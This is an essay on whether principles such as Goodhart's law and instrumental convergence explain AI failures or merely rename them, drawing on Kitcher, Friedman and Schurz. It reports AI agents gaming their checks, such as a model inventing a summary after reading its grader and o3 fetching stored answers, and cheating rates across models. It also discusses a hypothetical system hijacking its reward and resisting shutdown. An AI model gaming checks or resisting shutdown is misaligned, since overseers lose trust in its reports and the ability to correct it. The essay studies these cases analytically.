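# Unification as an explanatory virtue in frameworks that classify AI failures

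## What it means to group AI failures under one principle

A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which an AI system behaves contrary to what its designers or users intended. Researchers often try to group many failure modes under one principle. One such principle is Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes hard for it. Researchers use it to group failures in which a system scores well but does the wrong thing. Another is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as power or survival. This principle is used for scenarios in which an AI system takes control away from people.

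In the philosophy of science, *unification* means deriving or describing many different phenomena from one or a few principles. The usual example is Newton's mechanics, which covers a falling stone and the orbit of the Moon with the same laws. Some philosophers hold that explanation consists in unification, and many others count it in a theory's favour. But a common name can look like a common principle, and the difference matters in practice for AI failures. Understanding why a system failed gives an engineer some idea of what to change, but knowing only what the failure is called doesn't.

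### Three real cases and an imagined one

Two of the cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high numerical reward. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, the designers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the agent was not touching the brick. Lifting and placing a brick is difficult, and the agent instead collected the reward by flipping the red brick over so that its bottom face pointed upwards.

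The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) follows the same pattern. Most people think the goal of the video game CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

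Language models do similar things in office work. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of small tasks, each described in its own text file, and left one file empty. The prompt mentioned that code would loosely check for an answer to every task in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking code, and made up a summary. Every frontier model in the study exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

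These are cases of *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended result. Many writers call it "reward hacking".

The takeover case extends a hypothetical from Krakovna and colleagues, in which a very advanced system hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value. People might notice, switch the machine off and restore the old reward, so a system whose goal is a high number has a reason to stop them, and therefore to acquire whatever would let it do so. Nobody has seen that whole sequence, but parts of it have happened. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation, compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company. Reward gaming was a contributing factor.

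### How the cases come under a principle

A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for the real goal. Designers use proxies because the goal is hard to write down or measure. In the block task, the goal is a stack and the proxy is the height of one face. In the boat race, the goal is a fast finish and the proxy is the score. In the office task, the proxy is a loose format check.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It drops the hedge "tend to" and covers any measure at all, whereas Goodhart was writing about regularities that a government observes and then tries to use. Manheim and Garrabrant quote the 1975 wording in *Categorizing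 Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and think that people have stretched the term, perhaps to the point of ambiguity. They define a *Goodhart effect* more narrowly, as optimisation causing a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms.

The block case fits the principle in three steps. When someone lifts and places blocks in the ordinary way, a high bottom face indicates a stacked block. Training then searches for whatever raises the bottom face. Flipping the block raises that face without stacking anything, so height no longer indicates a stack in the behaviour training finds. The boat race and the invented summary follow the same steps.

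Instrumental convergence leaves out the details of a system's goal. For example, one system might aim to keep its reward signal high, while another that manages a city's traffic aims to keep journeys short. Neither can achieve its goal once it is switched off, so both have a reason to prevent that, and this inference doesn't depend on rewards or traffic. The imagined hijacking falls under both principles. It is a case of a proxy diverging from a goal until the system overwrites its reward signal, and of convergent means once the system starts to guard the machine.

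Recent proposals group many more than three cases under one principle. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey wordy answers, flattery of the user, made-up reasoning and tampering with the evaluator. They define the "proxy gap" as the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward for a given output, and argue that these problems are "simply different strategies for exploiting" this gap.

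### Sorting, predicting, explaining

A framework can sort cases, help people predict new ones, or explain why they happen, but doing one of these well doesn't guarantee doing the others well.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, only classifies them. It files the boat race under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", one of seven risk domains, and records the AI as the main cause, the intent as unintentional and the timing as post-deployment. The timing entry is odd, since OpenAI described a training experiment. This classification helps readers find similar cases but doesn't explain why the boat went in circles.

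Prediction asks for more. Someone who predicts from Goodhart's law has to say beforehand which systems will fail and under how much optimisation. The popular wording gives neither, and as a universal claim it has easy counterexamples. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, supplies one. Let *R* be the reward the designers intend and *R̂* the proxy, and suppose that

*R̂* = *R* + *c*

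for some constant *c*. The proxy gives the wrong number for every output (unless *c* is zero), yet it ranks all outputs exactly as *R* does. Picking the output with the highest *R̂* is then the same as picking the one with the highest *R*, however many candidates one searches. This matters for the proxy gap, because Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising under an information bottleneck, while Wahi, who builds on their framework, points out that a simplified score can still preserve the ordering a task needs. To predict anything, one must also know where the proxy's errors lie and whether the optimiser can reach them. A small change in behaviour may land on an error close by; a large one may stay where the proxy is accurate.

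Explaining a failure is different from predicting it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 gamed its instructions more than any other model they tested. That finding gives some basis for predicting what Grok 4 will do in a new task, but it doesn't explain why. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. This is more than a label because it implies that the task specification should change. In their block-stacking example, a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

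It is less clear how far that explanation reaches. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, contrasts the boat with OpenAI's model o3. The boat agent had no general knowledge of what people intend in a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. o3 produced a plan to fetch the precomputed answer from the scoring system instead of writing the fast program the task called for. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Both cases involve a faulty scoring method, but o3's also requires an explanation of why a system that can state the intention does not act on it.

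Part of the answer may lie in training, which developers control. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models with versions of the same models that had further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In all four pairs, the further-trained version gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The comparison isn't clean, because some of the earlier models were too weak at the harder tasks to have a chance of cheating.

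### The dormitive virtue

The classic example of a failed explanation comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). A group of doctors ask a candidate for their profession why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they applaud and admit him.

Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects philosophers' complaints about the answer that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. One is that the answer is circular. If having a dormitive virtue is just reliably putting people to sleep, the answer repeats the question. Another is that if the virtue is some further thing inside the opium, it is mysterious, because nobody knows anything about it except that it puts people to sleep. A third is that the answer lacks the causal detail that the modern explanation provides. Opium contains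 alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble substances the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain.

If "Goodhart's law" means only that optimised proxies diverge from goals, and diverging means things like flipping the block, then citing the law to explain why the agent flipped the block only restates what it did. This is *relabelling*, which gives many cases a common name without adding anything that predicts, explains or helps to change them. Saying that a system seized power because "it has power-seeking tendencies" is open to the same objection.

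The objection is easy to overuse. As Taylor remarks, even the dormitive virtue directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings, and that is at least the right place to look. Labels also make examples easier to find. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, and an engineer who knows the name can search the list for cases similar to a strange new failure. They also retell the story of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold applied even to his food, and people remember that story far better than a definition. A shared term also saves colleagues some explanation, but it can obscure distinctions. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote their paper partly because discussion under one loose term had ignored the differences between mechanisms.

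### What framework authors hope to gain

Frameworks that group AI failures under one principle are usually meant to do more than classify them. Manheim and Garrabrant's aim is among the more modest. They hope that a clearer account of the mechanisms will help people understand such failures in economic regulation, public policy and machine learning. Wang and colleagues arrange detection and repair methods by the part of the process each one acts on, and they say their framework also explains how small learned shortcuts can grow into deception. Wahi wants to know which defences carry over from one way of optimising a system to another.

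The biggest hope for such classifications is that a consistent one will lead to solutions for entire classes of problems, including problems nobody has identified yet. But a solution works for a whole class only if all the problems in it share the feature that the solution acts on. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opiate receptors, will wake a patient sedated by morphine but not one sedated by barbiturates, although morphine and barbiturates both cause sleep.

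### What a judge of such a framework must ask

Five questions distinguish a principle that explains AI failures from one that only renames them. Their order matters because a principle loose enough to fit anything will seem to do well on the later questions.

1. Does it exclude anything? If the agent flips the block, the proxy failed; if the agent stacks the block, the proxy was good enough. Someone who can say this only afterwards has ruled nothing out. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's device of writing a principle as an argument with blanks, and rules for filling them, gives a way to check.

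2. Does it run in the right direction? From the flipped block an observer can infer that the reward was faulty, and from the faulty reward that an agent might flip the block. Both inferences may be sound, but the flipping did not make the reward faulty.

3. Do the cases share a cause? *Epistemic Traps* (2026) presents confident falsehoods by language models as "formally isomorphic" to flattery of users: in both, the agent's model of the world fails to separate a simple proxy (fluency in one case, the user's agreement in the other) from the real objective. That may be right about the mathematics. A swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation too, and no one repairs a circuit by oiling a pendulum.

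4. Does the unification count as evidence? That a principle covers sixty failures sounds like sixty reasons to believe it. If its author built it to cover those sixty, the fit is much less impressive.

5. Do measured failures behave as the grouping says? If "cheating" names a single disposition, an agent's rate in one kind of task should be some guide to its rate in another. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories of task with planted opportunities to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cheated in 100 percent of episodes in the knowledge-work category and on none of the software-engineering tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 100 percent of knowledge-work episodes and 2 percent of board games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a test across 21 text-based games, likewise reports that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. A defender of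 the single disposition has a reply, since some planted bugs were easier to find than others, and uneven opportunities would produce uneven rates by themselves. The defender can also point to the overall averages in *CheatBench*, which run from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7, a spread that does look like a general difference between agents.

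## Writing the principle as an argument and checking that it excludes something

Almost any AI failure fits Goodhart's law if "proxy" may refer to whatever the system turned out to be good at. To see whether the law excludes anything, we have to write it out in enough detail to show where it stops applying. Philosophers who identify explanation with unification had to do the same for physics and biology, because they needed to tell one principle from several joined together. None of their proposals works completely, but the ways they fail are useful for judging frameworks about AI.

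### Friedman's count of laws

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. One of his examples is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Before it, physicists had to accept separately that gases roughly obey the Boyle-Charles law (which relates pressure, volume and temperature), that they obey Graham's law (about how fast they spread), and that they have the heat capacities they do. All three facts follow from the laws of mechanics applied to molecules, and the same laws also give Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies.

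The difficulty is how to count laws. Anyone can turn two laws into one by joining them with "and", but this doesn't help anyone understand gases or falling stones. Breaking sentences into parts before counting doesn't solve the problem, because we can logically divide any sentence into as many parts as we like. For instance, the laws of mechanics are equivalent to the statements "gases obey the Boyle-Charles law" and "if gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, then the laws of mechanics hold" taken together.

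Friedman's answer was to count only the parts that people could accept independently. Roughly, someone can accept one statement independently of another if they could have enough evidence for it without having enough for the other. Nobody has evidence for that odd "if" statement except by already having evidence for mechanics, so mechanics counts as one law. Boyle-Charles-and-Galileo counts as two, because each half has its own experiments. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?* (2017), restate the account as four conditions. A law X explains a law Y if

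1. X entails Y,
2. people can accept Y independently of X,
3. X doesn't break up into parts that people can accept independently of it, and
4. X has at least two consequences that people can accept independently of X and of each other.

A reader can already apply this to a framework for AI failures. If "Goodhart's law" is only shorthand for saying that all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms occur, it is a conjunction of four claims, each with its own evidence, and on Friedman's count it does not reduce the number of independent claims. To reduce that number, the law would have to be a single claim from which the four mechanisms follow.

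In 1976, Philip Kitcher published a counterexample to Friedman's third condition, which implies that a conjunction of separately supported laws never explains anything. Physicists combine the Boyle-Charles law with the first law of thermodynamics to explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat, yet people can accept either law without the other. Many philosophers thought this refuted Friedman's theory.

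Roche and Sober think that it defeats only one version. They replace ordinary entailment with a stricter relation, in which the entailment must depend on every non-logical term in the premises. "Roses are red and snow is white" entails "roses are red", but it would do so whatever term replaced "snow", so the second half of the sentence isn't needed. In the derivation about the expanding gas, both laws are needed. With this change, a conjunction can explain something new, although it still can't explain its own halves.

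They then raise an objection they consider more serious. In AI terms, suppose two companies accept the same general law about proxies and the same two narrower laws that follow from it, one about game scores and one about answer checkers. One company has tested each narrower law in its own experiments. The other has evidence only for the general law and has deduced the rest. On Friedman's account, the general law explains the narrower ones only for the company that ran the experiments, even though both companies accept the same laws. Roche and Sober reply that evidence affects whether people are justified in *believing* that one law explains another, but shouldn't affect whether it does.

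Friedman's account also fails if we consider only whether such evidence is possible in principle, regardless of who has it. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all young ravens are black" together with "all old ravens are black", and there could be enough evidence to accept either half but not the whole. So "all ravens are black" no longer counts as one law. Every other generalisation can be split in the same way, so the account implies that no generalisation explains anything.

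### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher counts kinds of argument instead of laws in his own account, which he introduced in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and developed in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). On this view, scientists understand more when they can derive many different conclusions using the same few patterns of argument.

He builds the notion of a pattern from an ordinary sentence, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia." (An allele is a version of a gene, and an organism homozygous for it carries two copies.) Replacing some of the words with letters gives a *schematic sentence*, "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". *Filling instructions* restrict what may replace the letters. Here, A must be replaced with the name of an allele and P with the name of an observable trait. A schematic argument is a sequence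 of schematic sentences. A *classification* records which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules. An argument pattern consists of the schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification.

One sentence about sickle cells isn't an argument yet. For a full pattern Kitcher turns to the genetics that biologists took from Gregor Mendel around 1900. Slightly simplified, it runs:

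1. There are two alleles, A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. The individuals in this family tree have these combinations of alleles. (A check that this agrees with their visible traits goes with the line.)
4. A parent passes on each of its two alleles with probability ½.
5. So the expected distribution of allele combinations among the offspring is D.
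6. So the expected distribution of traits among the offspring is E.

Lines 1 to 4 are premises, line 5 follows from 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and line 6 follows from 5 and 2. For two Aa parents, D is a quarter AA, half Aa and a quarter aa, so E is three quarters with trait P and one quarter with P′.

The pattern excludes traits that depend on several genes and traits for which neither allele fully dominates, because it cannot be filled in correctly for them. Geneticists revised the pattern to cover such cases. One revision allowed for many genes with many alleles but assumed that parents pass on different genes independently. That assumption is wrong for genes on the same chromosome, which tend to be inherited together, so the next version replaced it with a line that takes a different probability for each pair of genes. Geneticists could make these revisions because the old pattern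 was definite enough for them to see which cases it missed.

Kitcher says that a pattern is more *stringent* the harder its conditions are to satisfy. A pattern is no use if it puts no restrictions on an argument's words or logic, since any argument then fits it, or if it restricts both so tightly that only the original argument fits.

The last piece is the *explanatory store*. People can derive some of the statements they accept from others in many ways, and the explanatory store is the set of derivations that best unifies all those statements. A derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to this store, so nobody can tell whether it explains by looking at it alone. A set of patterns ranks higher if it yields more conclusions from fewer, more stringent patterns. Kitcher also forbids using patterns selectively, so someone who accepts a pattern as explaining the path of Mars can't reject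 it for Venus. Likewise, anyone who derives the boat's circling from Goodhart's law has to accept the same derivation wherever its premises hold, even for a system its owners are happy with.

Kitcher gives no general rule for trading off the number of patterns, their stringency and the number of conclusions, and no general measure of stringency. He allows that for some bodies of belief there may be no fact about which set of patterns is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes the missing rule and Kitcher's reply that the verdict on particular explanations will often be clear enough. The verdict isn't clear for AI failures, even if it is for flagpoles and their shadows. Suppose that one loose pattern covers sixty recorded failures and four strict patterns cover forty-five of them. Kitcher's criteria don't settle which is the better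 unification. The choice between the popular version of Goodhart's law and Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms is roughly of this kind.

### Goodhart's law as a pattern

There is no agreed argument pattern for Goodhart's law, but a reasonable attempt has five lines:

1. Training or search selects system S for high M.
2. M stands in for the goal G.
3. Under condition C, some outcomes have high M and low G.
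4. C holds, and selection reaches those outcomes.
5. So S scores high on M and low on G.

The first four lines are premises. S stands for the name of an AI system, M for the name of something the training or search process actually measures, and G for a description of what the designers wanted. "Reaches" has to mean that selection settles on one of the bad outcomes. If it only means that the search comes across one at some point, line 5 doesn't follow.

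Most of the principle's content is in C. The loose version leaves C unspecified, requiring only that M and G diverge in some way, so the only way to find out whether C held is to look at what the system did. This version still excludes a few cases as long as the filling instructions for M apply. For instance, it doesn't cover a boat that runs aground because training stopped too early, since that boat scores badly on points as well as on racing. If M is also left unspecified, a defender can always find some quantity on which the failed system did well, so the principle excludes nothing.

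A strict version specifies C beforehand, as a condition that people can check without watching the trained system. A simple choice for C is that some outcome the system can reach fails G but scores higher on M than any reachable outcome that achieves G. In a small task, an engineer could check this by listing the outcomes. The condition plausibly holds for the boat race, since the circling agent outscored human players on average, although that comparison doesn't cover every possible way of finishing the race.

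This version rules out Wahi's proxy that is off by a constant, because no failure can outscore a success under that proxy. It would also rule out a boat that kept circling after the designers began rewarding only its finishing position. That would be a real and puzzling failure, but circling would no longer earn any reward, so an engineer would have to look for another explanation, perhaps behavior left over from earlier training.

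The Lego case fits less well. If the two bricks are the same size, a red brick lying upside down on the table has its bottom face about one brick high, which is roughly where the face would be if the red brick sat on the blue one. Flipping therefore gets about as much reward as stacking, and it was favoured because it is easier. So the simple filling for C doesn't clearly cover one of the best-known examples of specification gaming, and a defender has to revise it, much as the geneticists revised Mendel. The new condition could be that a failing outcome scores about as high as success and that an untrained agent reaches it by chance far more often than it reaches success. A researcher can check this in advance too, by letting an untrained arm move at random and counting how often each outcome occurs. Theory and experiment have produced better candidates for C than these two, but even a crude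 one shows what the loose version of the principle leaves out.

### Instrumental convergence as a pattern

For instrumental convergence the lines might be:

1. Agent A chooses means to its goal G.
2. G belongs to class K.
3. For most goals in K, means X helps.
4. A can see that X helps, and can take it.
5. So A pursues X.

The word "most" weakens this argument, because A's goal may be an exception, in which case all four premises would be true and the conclusion false. Kitcher prefers explanations to be deductive, and this one can be if its conclusion is about an expected share, as in Mendel's pattern. If most goals in K favour X, and agents take the means that their goals favour, then most agents with goals drawn evenly from K will pursue X. This conclusion tells us less about any single system, and it depends on how systems acquire their goals. "Helps" must also mean that X's benefits outweigh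 its drawbacks, since a system may gain a little from an extra server and still have no reason to break into one.

The class K has the same role here as C in the Goodhart pattern. In the loose version, K is just whichever goals make X useful, so line 3 is true by definition, and any agent that fails to seek power must have had a goal outside K. For a strict version, let X be preventing one's own shutdown, and let K contain the goals that need another year of the agent's own work and that nobody else would take over if it stopped. A system that has to keep a city's traffic moving all year, with no replacement ready, has a goal in K, but a system that had to translate one document and has delivered it doesn't. If the translator resisted shutdown anyway, the strict version wouldn't cover the failure. A defender could suggest that it had a hidden goal of being ready for the next document, and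 might be right, but that new claim needs its own evidence. Line 4 also excludes cases such as a heating system that stays on because a relay has stuck, which isn't pursuing its survival because a thermostat can't work out that staying on would help it. Which K a theorist may reasonably choose is a large question about the formal theorems, but the choice excludes nothing unless somebody makes it before looking at the agent.

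The translator would be a failure that instrumental convergence doesn't explain, but it wouldn't refute the principle, just as a trait that depends on five genes doesn't refute Mendel's arithmetic. To refute the principle, we would need cases in which the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. Suppose many systems had a year of work left, understood that they could prevent their shutdown with little effort, were able to do so, and still let people switch them off. Then either line 3 would be false for these goals or the systems wouldn't be choosing means to goals as line 1 assumes.

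### Patterns that would fit anything

Unification is *spurious* when the pattern behind it is so loose that it would fit any facts. Kitcher knew that his account was at risk of this, and his example is theological:

1. Whatever God wants, happens.
2. God wants P.
3. So P.

With this one pattern a person can derive every fact. If only the numbers of patterns and conclusions counted, it would unify more than any science. Kitcher replies that the pattern isn't stringent, because any sentence can replace P. He adds a formal requirement, which involves relaxing a pattern's filling instructions so that any expression of the right grammatical type may replace each letter. If the relaxed pattern can yield any sentence, the unification is spurious, and the pattern's remaining vocabulary is, in his word, "idling".

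Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, doubts that stringency can do this job. One can always make the pattern more stringent by adding a condition, such as that whatever God wants happens provided that He has white hairs, and then adding that He has them. This example seems weaker than Schurz thinks, because the conclusion is still a bare P, which any sentence can replace. Kitcher's formal requirement therefore rules out the version with white hairs as easily as the original.

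Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, gives a better example. He starts from a respectable biological pattern that explains why two groups of organisms share a trait. The groups descend from a common ancestor whose members had the trait, the trait is heritable, and nothing intervened to change it. Roland puts "God willed that" in front of each premise and adds the premise that whatever God wills obtains. The conclusion is still that members of both groups have the trait, so the new pattern can't yield just any sentence. It has exactly as many correct fillings as the biological one, since every filling of one gives a filling of the other. Doing this to every pattern in science produces a rival science with the same conclusions, the same number of patterns and the same stringency.

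Roland argues that Kitcher isn't entitled to the obvious reply that God explains nothing in the rival science and can be left out. For Kitcher, the explanatory parts of a theory are those that appear in its best patterns, and God appears in every pattern of the rival science. Calling God unnecessary therefore assumes that the ordinary patterns are better. Writing on AI can make the same kind of addition by accident. An ordinary explanation of why a language model invented a summary might be that the article was missing, the checking code looked only at the format, and training had rewarded passing checks. Putting "owing to optimisation pressure" in front of each clause makes the explanation sound more general but explains nothing new, and counting patterns and conclusions doesn't distinguish the two versions.

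Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, takes the problem further, with an argument that he first published in 2007. He claims that on Kitcher's criteria every statement explains itself. The pattern "α, therefore α", with any accepted statement in place of α, is no threat, because it is as loose as a pattern can be. But suppose that science already contains a good pattern for deriving the sizes of large objects, with conclusions of the form "α is bigger than the moon". Gijsbers constructs a rival:

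1. α is bigger than the moon.
2. So α is bigger than the moon.

The rival pattern's filling instructions allow only those objects that the good pattern covers, so it has the same conclusions and is at least as stringent. It also passes Kitcher's formal requirement, since even with the instructions relaxed it yields only sentences about things that are bigger than the moon. Replacing every pattern in science this way produces a set of arguments that merely repeat their premises but score as well as the originals. Gijsbers argues that the requirement is also too strong. "John planted it, and John plants only red roses" can be a good answer to the question of why a rose is red. That answer has the logical form "α; if α then β; so β". With its filling instructions relaxed, this form yields any sentence, so the requirement bans it.

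A defender of Kitcher could object that nobody would know how to fill in the moon pattern without first using the real one. This seems true and is a good reason to prefer the real pattern, but Kitcher's three criteria don't provide that reason.

For AI failures, the matching pattern would be "S scores high on M and low on G, so S scores high on M and low on G", restricted to the systems that the five-line Goodhart pattern covers. It covers exactly as many failures and is just as strict. The five-line pattern can turn into this one without anybody noticing. If the only evidence for line 4 is that the system ended up with a high score and a bad result, then line 4 restates line 5, and the derivation only repeats its conclusion. So people must be able to check C separately.

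A pattern isn't suspect just because it covers a lot. Schurz complains that Kitcher never says what is wrong with patterns that aren't stringent, and adds that physicists with a complete theory might derive every physical fact from one very general pattern. Schurz's example of a pattern suggests an answer. In it, one derives a body's acceleration by dividing the force on it by its mass. This pattern applies to every body in Newton's world, yet once the force and mass are given, it excludes every acceleration except one. A Goodhart pattern that covered every recorded failure would be no worse for it, as long as it also ruled out some behavior for each system.

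### Making each premise pay

In 1994, Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert developed a rival account that builds on Friedman's idea of reducing what people have to accept, but counts assumptions against an explanation. It also starts from a different intuition, that an explanation should be less puzzling than what it explains. In one of Schurz's examples, somebody sees a colleague, Peter, fly past a third-floor window and wants to know why. One answer is that he was flying past the fifth floor one second earlier. This is true, and physics connects the two events, but the answer is as puzzling as the question. A much better answer is that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet at the building. "The model fetched the stored solution because it had planned to fetch it" has the same weakness as the fifth-floor answer.

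For Schurz and Lambert, an explanation gives understanding if adding it makes a person's whole body of beliefs more unified. To measure this, they first break the beliefs into their smallest relevant parts, so that joining two laws with "and" doesn't make them count as one. They then separate the basic parts, which the person simply accepts, from those the person can derive from them. In Schurz's scoring, a new observation adds its full weight to the unification score if the person can derive it, and leaves the score unchanged if it stays basic. A hypothesis subtracts its weight if it is basic, and changes nothing if it follows from something else. Hypotheses usually weigh more than observations, so a law introduced to explain a single observation usually lowers the score, while a law that explains enough observations raises it.

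The effect is easiest to see in a simplified formula. Suppose that a law of weight *L* explains *n* observations, each of weight *o*, and that each observation needs an extra hypothesis of weight *h*. The change in unification is then

*n*(*o* − *h*) − *L*.

In the theological pattern, every fact needs its own speculation that God wanted it. Schurz gives such a speculation more weight than the fact it explains, so *h* is greater than *o*, and each further fact makes the total worse. Deriving a statement from itself adds no unification, since one still has to accept the statement as basic. Gijsbers agrees that Schurz's account escapes the problem he raised for Kitcher. Roland's rival science should fail here too, because it needs a claim about God's will on every line where the ordinary pattern has a plainer claim.

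Suppose a framework covers sixty failures and, with made-up weights, each failure adds 1 point to its score while the general principle subtracts 10. If the proxy in each case is a reward function that anyone can read in the code, it is an observation and subtracts nothing, so the score is 60 − 10 = 50. If the defender instead has to guess at a hidden proxy for each failure, and each guess subtracts 2, the score is 60 × (1 − 2) − 10 = −70. With only thirty such failures, it would be −40. So adding examples can lower a framework's score if each one needs its own unobserved proxy. The same goes for instrumental convergence if each agent needs its own unobserved goal.

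The numbers depend on the weights, and Schurz and Lambert don't supply any. Their account is comparative and leaves some pairs of belief systems unranked. A critic who thinks hidden goals are extravagant and a defender who thinks they are natural could choose different weights for this calculation and get opposite signs.

A more basic difficulty is that a generalisation can unify facts without explaining them. Gijsbers imagines that a tornado has destroyed a town and that the only surviving information about it is a list of its inhabitants, their clubs and whether they were bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. Adding "all Rotary members are bald" to the basic beliefs lets a historian derive many entries on the list, and with enough members the gain in unification outweighs the addition of another basic belief. Both Kitcher's account and Schurz and Lambert's then imply that John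 was bald because he belonged to the Rotary, which is absurd. The generalisation is true and economical, but accidental. A similar problem can arise in AI research. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested sometimes gamed its instructions. One can derive from this that Grok 4, one of those models, did so, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

Schurz accepts that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. He thinks that "explanation" works like "bird". Typical birds have wings and fly, but some birds lack one or the other, and no list of conditions fits every case. Typical explanations make the event expectable, give its causes, and unify it with other things. Usually the three go together. When they don't, people disagree about whether to call the result an explanation, and he sees little point in arguing about it. Schurz and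 Lambert also don't try to derive causation from unification. They add a theory of causation from outside and give derivations from causes a bonus, so readers need to check separately whether a framework has cause and effect the right way round.

### Naming a failure in advance

A reader can apply most of this by asking a framework's defender to name, before anyone looks at new cases, a failure that the principle would not cover. One can find such a failure by writing out the principle with its blanks, stating what may fill them, and then describing a case where one premise is false but the bad behaviour still occurs. The reader then asks what the defender would say if that failure turned up. A good answer is that it would need a different explanation. If the defender instead says that there must have been some other proxy, then the filling instructions for M never limited what could fill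 it.

The excluded failure should resemble the ones the framework is meant to explain. Excluding a meteorite strike on the data centre is a poor test of Goodhart's law, because nobody would expect the law to cover it.

Wang and colleagues' "proxy gap" between the true objective and the proxy reward is a good candidate for the check. They count flattery of the user as one way of exploiting it. Nearly every bad output has some such gap, because hardly any score is exactly right, but an output exploits the gap only if it scores well. Their account should therefore not cover a model that flatters users even though its training reward scores flattery below a frank answer. A developer who can read those scores could look for such a model. If the flattery persisted after enough further training that frank answers should have replaced it, a defender of the account would have to explain it by something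 other than that reward.

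## Checking the direction of explanation and whether the cases share a cause

A principle can exclude many cases and still have cause and effect the wrong way round. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is the height divided by tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres. This explains the shadow's length. Someone who has only measured the shadow can multiply 17.3 by tan 30° to get the pole's height. This second calculation uses the same law and is just as valid, but it doesn't explain the pole's height, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be that high.

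This is the *asymmetry problem*, in which two facts can each be derived from the other but only one explains the other. It was a serious difficulty for the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts. Both calculations are deductions of this kind. The obvious fix is to require explanations to cite causes, but Hempel did not want to rely on causation until someone had analysed it in clearer terms, and Kitcher hoped to do without it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher thought that judgements about causes only reflect which derivations belong to the most unified account of the world. So he had to show, without mentioning causes, that calculating poles from shadows would make that account less unified.

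### Kitcher's answer and the solar system

Kitcher points out that scientists already derive the sizes of objects from how they came into being and what has happened to them since. A flagpole is 10 metres high because a factory made it that long and nobody has shortened it, and the same kind of explanation works for mountains, stars and animals. He calls this the "origin and development" pattern. Adding a second pattern, which derives sizes from shadows, makes the result less unified because it brings no new conclusions. Using only the shadow pattern also makes the result less unified, because it loses conclusions about the many objects that don't cast shadows.

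A defender of the shadow pattern could say that an unlit tower *would* cast a shadow of a certain length if someone lit it, and that its height follows from this fact. Kitcher replies that this approach needs many patterns where one would do, because transparent objects would need a separate pattern (they would cast a shadow if someone painted them), and so would objects that shine. Gijsbers is uneasy about this exchange because claims about what would happen if someone lit the tower are closely related to causal claims, which Kitcher is trying to derive.

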